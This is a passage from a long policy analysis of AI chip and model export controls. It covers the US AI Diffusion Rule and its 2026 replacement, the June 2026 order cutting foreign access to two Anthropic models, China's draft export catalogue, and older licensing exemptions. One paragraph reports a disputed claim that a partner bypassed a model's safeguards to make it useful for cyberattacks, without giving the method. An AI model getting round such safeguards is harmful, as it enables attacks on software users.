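The rule showed how hard it is to decide which allies to favour. It put several NATO members in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Poland spends a larger share of its national income on defence than the United States does, and its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the decision. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. In January 2025, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, jointly objected to the US restrictions on some member states and their companies.

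The split also fitted badly with the EU's single market. A German company can normally send a server to its Polish branch as freely as to another German city. Under the rule, the shipment to Poland would have been a re-export to a middle country and would have needed American permission unless an exception applied. German customs officers have no routine border checks where they could enforce this.

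The quota might never have constrained many of these countries. Few were likely to buy 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, and American cloud companies could have built data centres there outside the quota. Much of the protest was about the tier's implication that the United States trusted a country less than its neighbour, even if that country had bought American weapons and hosted American troops.

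### Why BIS never enforced it

In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The protests may have influenced the decision, but the new president was also discarding much of his predecessor's policy, so the episode doesn't show that protests would have forced an administration committed to the tiers to abandon them.

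The rule then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review regulations. According to Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. In November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the tiers, the AIA exception and the control on model weights. However, the June 2026 order to Anthropic had already shown that the government could restrict a particular model by other means.

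### The rule that replaced it

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. (It calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term.) It mainly targets chip rental, through which a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training on one.

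An exporter must now get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to firms from the restricted countries. The limit applies to a single site or to several linked sites that work as one. BIS decides applications case by case and has published no criteria.

The new rule reaches further than an ordinary sale in several ways:

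- **Indirect customers.** The limit includes computing power that reaches a Chinese firm through a middleman, for example a Singapore company that trains a model on the Chinese firm's behalf.
- **Later changes of use.** A data centre that imported its chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents more than the limit to a Chinese firm.
- **Missing information.** If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

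Data centres that were already renting above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The main exception is for computing power used only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

Press reports converted the 12 million TPP into very different numbers of chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put it at about 750. Both are right, because they refer to different chips:

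| Chip | TPP per chip (approximate) | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

VOA doesn't name its chip, but the figure matches the B200. Either way, the limit is low for training a frontier model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips for its V3 model, and each H800 has about the same TPP as an H100, so that cluster would be more than twice the limit. The limit is also less than half of what a buyer in a middle country could have imported each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

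It is unclear how much this will slow Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The figures come from ChinaTalk's own model, and its previous estimate of the overall share, made in April 2026, was more than a third. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which appeared during a dispute within the administration over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

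The rule may face a legal challenge too. BIS earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which implies it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now argues that its 2023 test already covered rentals in which a restricted firm used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to come forward.

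### Five new destinations and relief for American owners

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. When BIS reviews applications, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of approval, but the rule sets no fixed standard for removing a country from the list.

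Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA.

The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is based in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and the quantity, type and destination of the chips. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a local competitor must apply for one. The American company does not need better security at its site to qualify for the exemption.

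BIS has a practical reason to treat American owners differently, because it can demand records from the parent company and fine it at home. But the commercial effect is large. A customer who needs computing power this year has a reason to choose the American provider, and a Malaysian competitor can't get the same relief because of its nationality. American operators must still obey the rule on renting to restricted firms.

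Some preferential treatment also remains outside the five countries. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and companies on a pre-approved list need no licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A separate part of the rule covers companies that design advanced chips and have them made elsewhere. Holland & Knight reports that Israeli designers cannot get one of the two kinds of approved status because Israel is not in the relevant country groups.

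### Places, owners and customers

The two rules give different results for the same shipment of H100s:

| Shipment | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to a French company in France with local customers | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 to a Polish company in Poland with local customers | Licence, counted against Poland's quota, unless the company had approval | No licence |
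| 1,000 to a Malaysian company in Malaysia with local customers | No licence, as a small order | Licence |
| 10,000 to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with local customers | No separate licence if the company had approval | No licence if the supplier reports monthly |
| 10,000 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland | Licence | Licence |
| 1,000 to a German company that rents them all to a Chinese developer | Exempt by place, though BIS now argues that the 2023 test required a licence | Licence |

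The AI Diffusion Rule based its exemptions mainly on location and ownership. The country list exempted trusted owners in trusted places, and universal approval let some of those owners build elsewhere. The new rule's exemptions depend first on who the customer is. A data centre in Germany loses its exemption if it rents too much to a Chinese firm, even though Germany is an ally. Location still matters in the five added countries, where it removes the exemption and American ownership restores it.

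Poland gains most from the change. It is now treated the same as Germany, because the new rule names neither country. Singapore and Malaysia were in the same tier as Poland in 2025 but now face stricter rules than they did then.

The new rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk reports that it does not cover a Chinese firm renting chips in Virginia, but expects the government to address this. The same firm would need a licence to do the same training run on the same chips in Frankfurt. The gap exists because the rule relies on export law, which applies when chips go abroad. A licence for developers or training runs could avoid it.

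## What happened when the United States and China moved to license the export of AI models?

In June 2026, the United States required an export licence for all foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models, with no exemption for allied countries. The requirement lasted 18 days. In October, China proposed export licences for the core technology of its most capable models, but not for using the models over the internet. The licensing rules were still a draft in mid-November, but a duty to register exports of the technology took effect immediately.

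### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen technology and security companies, according to Mondaq (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they could select together with the government. The order sets no nationality condition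 for partners and doesn't mention allied governments, so a British bank could become a partner but has no right to be one.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limit applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Export control is one of those powers, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later.

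### The letter of 12 June

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In it, the department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with added safeguards against misuse. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

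The two sides disagree about the reason. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make the model useful as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Each side had an interest in having its own account believed, and the government did not publish its evidence.

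The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic could therefore have applied for licences, but it had no time to do so before the restriction began. Just Security, a law journal, notes that the department has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

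Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its restriction applied to everyone whom US export rules define as foreign, so it treated Britain in the same way as Russia. The definition covers foreign governments, organisations not incorporated in the United States, and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

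The US government had a precedent for treating allies better, because the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights had exempted many recipients in favoured countries.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. An exemption for allies would not have solved this problem by itself. To readmit British users and keep out Russian ones, Anthropic would have had to check passports or similar documents for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Checking locations would have been easier, but it would have let in a Russian citizen in London. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it could collect data on citizenship. This could make a future order easier to apply country by country.

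### Why access by an employee can count as an export

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose a Canadian engineer works for an AI developer in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If her employer gives her a copy of a controlled model's weights, the law treats it as an export to Canada, even though the weights never leave California. It would not be an export if she had a green card. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

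It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review gives three reasons to doubt that this counts as a "release" of technology:

- BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.
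- The rule on foreign employees excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, although an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The department could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules already allow a similar risk of laborious copying with object code, which weakens that response.

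Rozenshtein suggests a different legal basis. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That argument supports restrictions on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, unless the developer's filters don't work. He also reads the House's remote-access bill as a sign that export law doesn't yet cover such use.

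Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. Anthropic did not sue.

### Who regained access first

The United States first eased the licence requirement on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) relays a report that these organisations were major US companies and government agencies.

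This exemption depended on a person's employer. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but an engineer at France's cybersecurity agency could not unless the annex named the agency. The government presumably trusted the listed organisations to supervise their staff, so it did not need to consider each employee's nationality.

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in all countries. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which ended the requirement for exports, re-exports and access by foreign employees, so allied users regained access at the same time as everyone else.

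### Allied governments and the "kill switch"

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The wording of the 12 June letter covered the institute because it was a foreign government agency, and the letter made no exception for safety testing. Anthropic's statement does not mention any special access for the institute after that date, and it is unclear whether the institute kept any.

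President Macron of France hosted the G7 leaders in Evian that week. They met the heads of AI companies there on 17 June, five days after the order was issued. The relief that followed nine days later went to selected organisations, with no general exemption for G7 members.

Commentators in allied countries objected that the order did not distinguish allies from other countries. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that the order treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as equally dangerous. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported calls for more technological sovereignty (less dependence on foreign suppliers). CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, wrote that the decision had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

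The French law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The terms of the order support him, since it singled out no ally and Americans lost the models too. But a company in Berlin that had built its product on Fable 5 still lost the model. It has the same reason to look for a second supplier as the middle-tier countries under the chip quotas, and Chinese open-weight models are an obvious candidate because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

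### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial release, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements.

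Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI faced no published order or formal licence requirement. Customers outside the preview group had to wait, whether they were American or foreign.

Meanwhile, officials were negotiating release standards with the developers. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to advanced models. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it was still secret.

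*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies, which may favour American firms. The provision is a jurisdictional exemption for domestic firms if the framework asks foreign open-weight developers to submit to review, but simply an exemption for open weights if the framework covers only American developers. The framework's text is secret, so it is impossible to tell which is correct.

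Allied governments face a similar uncertainty. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could not test models from American developers that join the framework before release without the US government's consent, even though British companies will use those models.

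### The argument over a "de facto" licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice, though it concedes that no single step did so. It points to the sequence of events. The government first shut down Anthropic's models, then asked OpenAI to limit a release, and OpenAI agreed. After June, every developer knew what might happen if it refused. The Center therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and says the Anthropic order starkly contradicts the executive order.

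The executive order's text supports the opposite view. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and the framework imposes no legal penalty for not participating. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That is evidence against a general system, but it adds to the suspicion that the government treated Anthropic differently. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

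The evidence best supports a conclusion between the two. The June letter required a licence only for foreign access to two models already in use. OpenAI's case looked more like a release licence because the company waited for approval before a wide launch. But OpenAI was complying with a request, and the evidence that it feared an order is circumstantial. One such launch doesn't establish that every developer must now wait for approval.

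Later steps have remained voluntary. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the AI accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. All six companies are American, and the accord doesn't exempt them from any duty that foreign developers have.

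Critics disagree about the label but still want clearer rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the United States lacks both a standard process for assessing frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. The lack of published rules creates a further problem for foreign firms, which can challenge a country list or lobby to join it but can't tell whether an unpublished practice exempts them.

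### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would ban the export of 6 AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

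The announcement combines a draft with a rule already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export had begun before 16 October. The official text, which 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, requires registration when:

- a firm transfers ownership of the technology abroad
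- a firm licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity
- the commerce ministry specifically requires it

The third condition makes it harder for a company to escape licensing by moving abroad. ChinaTalk (2026) connects this condition with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that such a sale would need an export licence in future, wherever the company had moved.

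Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft, and no final version is known to have followed. Early evidence suggests that registration has not stopped releases. A social media account of China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This account comes from the government and covers two prominent firms, so it doesn't show how smaller firms fare.

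### Three thresholds for a large model

Under the draft, a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten

"Core technology" includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code and methods for making training or operation more efficient. A firm could therefore need a licence to export a training method even if it kept the finished model at home.

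The first threshold matches the one in the US state laws but would currently cover no Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceed the second threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The number of parameters captures models that the computation test misses because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model activates only a small part of its network for each token. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

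6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This model would reach the parameter threshold with only 6% of the computation in the first test. The parameter test also has a weakness, since a developer could stay below the threshold by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. But many developers are moving toward larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

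The ranking test is the least predictable. The draft counts public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't specify whose ranking decides. ChinaTalk points out that ranking organisations often disagree, and that a place in the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough. A model could also fall out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, and its exporter might then no longer need a licence.

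Separate entries in the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and offered as a service. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would generally need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these controls could apply even if the data never leave China.

### Exports that would remain free

China's commerce ministry says licensing depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection between the customer's software and the provider's) doesn't receive the technology, so the provider wouldn't need a licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would be an export.

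The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain from the rules. It would grant automatic licences for new open releases and for deployments on a Chinese provider's own cloud abroad. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that, according to the ministry, firms could export in these cases as soon as they had registered.

The draft makes licensing easier when a provider installs a model in a cloud it owns. Alibaba, for example, could get an automatic licence to install a restricted model in its own data centre in Singapore, but would need an ordinary licence to install it on a Singaporean company's servers there. The draft thus favours Chinese cloud companies abroad, much as the US chip rule of November 2026 favours American ones.

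The draft's treatment of open releases limits what it can achieve, because once a developer publishes weights under an automatic licence, foreign competitors and militaries can download them too. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministry has not published all the details of the easier procedures, so officials may still attach conditions. Meanwhile, Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that Indian and other foreign businesses that build on Chinese models face uncertainty about future releases. ChinaTalk adds that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

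### Does China favour any country?

The ministry says the revision isn't aimed at any particular country, region or entity, and the announcement contains no country list. But a ministry spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xinhua, 2026) reports that the promise covers exports needed for building AI capacity, sharing technology and making common rules.

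This promise is the closest the Chinese proposal comes to a jurisdictional exemption. It would depend on membership of an organisation, so a government could qualify by gaining admission. However, the promise is limited to certain purposes, and the spokesperson did not say whether "convenience" means an automatic licence or a faster decision. The ministry already collects the destination country through the interim registration form, so it has the information it would need to treat members differently.

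### Controlling access or transfer

The table compares the US order as it stood on 12 June with the Chinese draft. It assumes that the American model is Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the Chinese model meets one of the three thresholds but none of the restrictions on training data.

| Case | US order (withdrawn on 30 June 2026) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in Paris uses the model online | Licence | No licence |
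| The bank runs the model on its own servers in Paris | Licence | Licence |
| The developer runs the model in its own data centre in France | Licence | Automatic licence |
| A foreign engineer uses the model at the developer's office in its home country | Licence, unless the engineer is a permanent resident | Probably none, because the technology stays in the country |
| The developer publishes the weights | Unclear, because US export rules exclude published software | Automatic licence |

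The American approach fits the danger of hacking better because an attacker needs only to use a capable model, and the order cut off that use. But the order also cut off companies in allied countries that use the same models to find and fix their own security flaws, and it depended on a reading of export law that courts may reject.

The Chinese approach is easier to apply because a developer knows when it hands over weights or source code but may not know each online user's nationality. It also preserves foreign sales. But a criminal abroad could still use a restricted Chinese model through its website, so the licence for large models would do little to prevent such misuse. ChinaTalk therefore describes the large-model controls as mainly a protection of intellectual property. That protection is incomplete, since a foreign competitor with online access could still try to copy the model by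 distillation.

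## What happened when older licensing regimes exempted favoured countries?

The United States has let many military goods go to Canada without a licence since 1954. It narrowed that exemption in 1999, after buyers had used Canada as a route to China, Iran and Pakistan, and widened it again once Canada had tightened its own controls. Britain abolished its list of favoured gambling territories in 2014, when operators without a British licence held most of the online market. Two newer American exemptions remain in force, one for arms exports to Australia and the United Kingdom and the other for investors from four allied countries. Both depend on the ally running adequate controls of its own. All of these exemptions took effect, unlike the country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule.

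### Arms exports to Canada before 1999

American companies generally need a State Department licence to export military equipment, technical data such as design drawings, and services such as training a foreign army. The exemption for Canada grew out of the two countries' shared border, their trade and their joint defence of North America, according to *Defense Trade* (2002), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Canada was then the only country with such an exemption.

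Exporters using the exemption did not need a licence, but the rest of the law still applied. They had to register with the State Department, decide whether the item qualified and tell the buyer not to re-export it without American approval. Under the 1994 terms, the goods had to stay in Canada for use by Canadian citizens or return to the United States. Canada had no register of approved buyers, so exporters largely had to trust what buyers told them.

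Another gap existed because Canada did not control all the exports that the United States did. For example, a company needed no Canadian licence to export radiation-hardened microchips or equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons.

The State Department identified 19 criminal investigations and seizures connected with the exemption. In three of them the goods reached a country that Washington would not have approved:

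- An American defence company sent components and manuals to a factory it had set up in Canada, assembled communication systems there and exported them to Pakistan. The State Department had already refused to allow such exports to Pakistan.
- Fifty-eight armoured vehicles that the Canadian armed forces had bought from the United States went to Europe and then to Iran.
- A Chinese national set up a company in Canada, bought a long-range infrared camera under the exemption and shipped it to China. He then ordered another 400.

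The other 16 cases were attempted diversions or technical breaches. When an American supplier told a Chinese buyer that it could not export infrared equipment to China, the buyer suggested sending it through a Canadian company. An Iranian intelligence group set up a Canadian company to buy parts for Hawk missile systems. The United States sought extradition but failed, and the case collapsed. In one harmless case, a company used the exemption to send a Swedish customer's engine to Canada for repair, which the rules did not allow.

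These cases show that hostile buyers knew about the exemption and made plans that relied on it. They don't show how often it failed, because the government had no central record of the exporters who used it and so could not compare violations with lawful shipments. A licence requirement would not have prevented every diversion. An official would probably have approved the export of armoured vehicles to the Canadian army, for example, and the diversion in that case happened when the vehicles were later resold.

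The evidence that licences would have made a difference is stronger in some of the 23 cases that exporters reported themselves. In a few, exporters had supplied technical manuals and software support without approval, and the State Department said it would probably have refused them licences. In another, the government had barred the company from exporting at all and was investigating it for diverting military equipment to Iran.

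### How the United States and Canada repaired the exemption

In April 1999, the State Department began requiring licences for many items that Canada's exemption had covered, including all firearms, guided missiles, spacecraft and military encryption. The exemption remained for other items, and within months the American and Canadian governments had agreed on a way to restore much of what had been removed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), Canada promised in October 1999 to improve its export controls in return for a revision of the American rules.

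Canada then extended its controls to everything on the US Munitions List, a catalogue of military items. In April 2001 it opened a register of people and companies allowed to receive exempt goods. It also agreed to require US approval before anyone re-exported the goods or passed them to another user inside Canada.

The United States widened its licence exemption for exports to Canada again on 30 May 2001. Some rockets, communications satellites and encryption devices no longer needed a licence. Private buyers now had to be registered instead of holding Canadian citizenship, so permanent residents and people with two nationalities could qualify. Missile technology still needed a licence, and the new terms also required one for advanced infrared detectors, the kind of equipment that the Chinese buyers had tried to get. The exemption is still in force and has the same basic structure.

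GAO completed its review less than a year after the new terms took effect, too early to tell whether diversions had fallen. It found that exporters and officials struggled to apply the exemption. The State Department told customs officers that one company's smokeless gunpowder was exempt, then later told them it needed a licence. In another case, the department wrongly refused the exemption for target aircraft that an exporter wanted to bring in for NATO exercises. The exporter cancelled its plans, and NATO had to cancel the remaining exercises.

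Border checks offered little protection. Customs officials said they inspected less than 1% of exports. About 400 of roughly 7,500 inspectors worked on exports, spread over 301 ports, and at one port nobody checked exports when the only full-time export inspector was off duty. Some of these weaknesses also affected licensed goods, but an exemption makes them more serious because no official has examined the sale beforehand and prosecutors may have few documents to prove that an exporter broke the law on purpose. Agents often had to go undercover to get that proof.

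GAO advised that before exempting another country, the government should settle which items to control, who could have access to them and how the two countries' laws would fit together. It also wanted regular reviews of any new exemption and enough enforcement to catch violators. The customs service warned that each further exemption would be harder to police.

### Arms exports to Australia and the United Kingdom since 2024

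The United States began negotiating similar exemptions with Australia and the United Kingdom in 2000. A law passed that year allowed new exemptions only under a binding agreement with a country whose export controls were "at least comparable" to American ones. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 exempted some transfers among approved companies, but a broader exemption came only after the three countries formed AUKUS, a security partnership, in 2021.

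Congress ordered the broader exemption in its defence law for 2024, on condition that the State Department first certified the two countries' controls. The department did so in August 2024, and its interim rule took effect on 1 September, according to the U.S. Department of State (2024). The final rule, the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), followed on 30 December 2025. A transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

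- It takes place within Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
- Every party is a national government body, an American company registered with the State Department, or an Australian or British "authorised user".
- The item is not on the excluded-technology list.
- Its value is below the level at which the government must notify Congress of an arms export.

Congress has since loosened the last of these limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence law for 2026 removed the duty to notify Congress of exempt exports.

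A manufacturer in Michigan needs no licence to send drawings of an eligible vehicle part to an authorised user in Adelaide, and the Adelaide firm may pass them to an authorised user in Bristol. But the Adelaide firm must get American approval to send them to a partner in Tokyo, although Japan is also a close ally.

The authorised-user list addresses the weakness that the Chinese and Iranian buyers had exploited in Canada. A company set up in Australia must pass checks by the Australian and US governments before it can receive anything. The arrangement also covers exports from Australia and Britain. The Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024) explains that authorised users gain exemptions from Australian export law, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* says that Britain has a general licence for transfers among the three countries.

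The most sensitive items, including many missile technologies, are on the excluded-technology list and still need licences. Each of the three countries has its own version of the list, and the U.S. Department of State expects the versions never to match perfectly because they build on different national control lists. The department reviewed three months of licence requests for the other two countries and found that its list ruled out the exemption for about 18% of them. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

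### How much exporters have used the AUKUS exemption

In about May 2025, Naval Technology reported, citing British ministers, that there were 98 authorised users in the United Kingdom and 344 in Australia, with another 171 British applicants waiting. The total had grown to more than 700 by the end of the year. Australia had more users early on partly because it could transfer companies that had already joined under the earlier treaty.

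Membership doesn't show how much trade uses the exemption, and no government has published a count of exempt shipments. A year after the exemption began, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, surveyed its members. It reported that they had used the exemption but were still held back by the long list of excluded technologies and the limits on re-export. Its members would gain from looser rules, so their complaints are predictable. British MPs and researchers were also disappointed, saying in September 2025 that companies remained cautious because progress seemed to have stalled (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*, 2025).

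The State Department's 18% figure supports this, since it implies that the list did not rule out the exemption for the other 82% of licence requests. Some of those requests must have failed another condition, for example because the buyer was not an authorised user. Others probably came from exporters who could have used the exemption but preferred a licence. That would be a sensible choice for a cautious company, because a licence records an official's decision, while a company that relies on an exemption bears the risk of having misread the rules. Some exporters to Canada had likewise applied for licences to ship goods that others sent without one.

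Both governments have tried to change this. Senior officials exchanged letters on 18 February 2026, and their joint factsheet, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026), urges companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The State Department also no longer expedites every licence application for the two countries, only those for exports that cannot use an exemption.

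The exemption has not spread to other allies. The State Department declined requests from commenters on the rule to add Canada and to let the three countries themselves approve re-exports to NATO members. The MPs and researchers who spoke in September 2025 also thought it too early to invite other countries, because the original three had not yet proved that the idea worked.

### Online gambling in Britain under the 2005 Act

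Britain's Gambling Act 2005 favoured foreign operators in two ways, one of them an exemption by omission. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's official notes to the law that later replaced these rules, the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* (2014), explain that an online operator needed a British licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. A company with all its servers abroad could take bets from customers in Leeds without a licence from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator.

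Gambling operators regulated in the favoured countries could also advertise. The Act made it a crime to advertise foreign gambling, but exempted gambling regulated in Gibraltar or the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Ministers could exempt other places by adding them to a list, known as the White List. By 2014 it contained the Isle of Man, Alderney, Tasmania, and Antigua and Barbuda.

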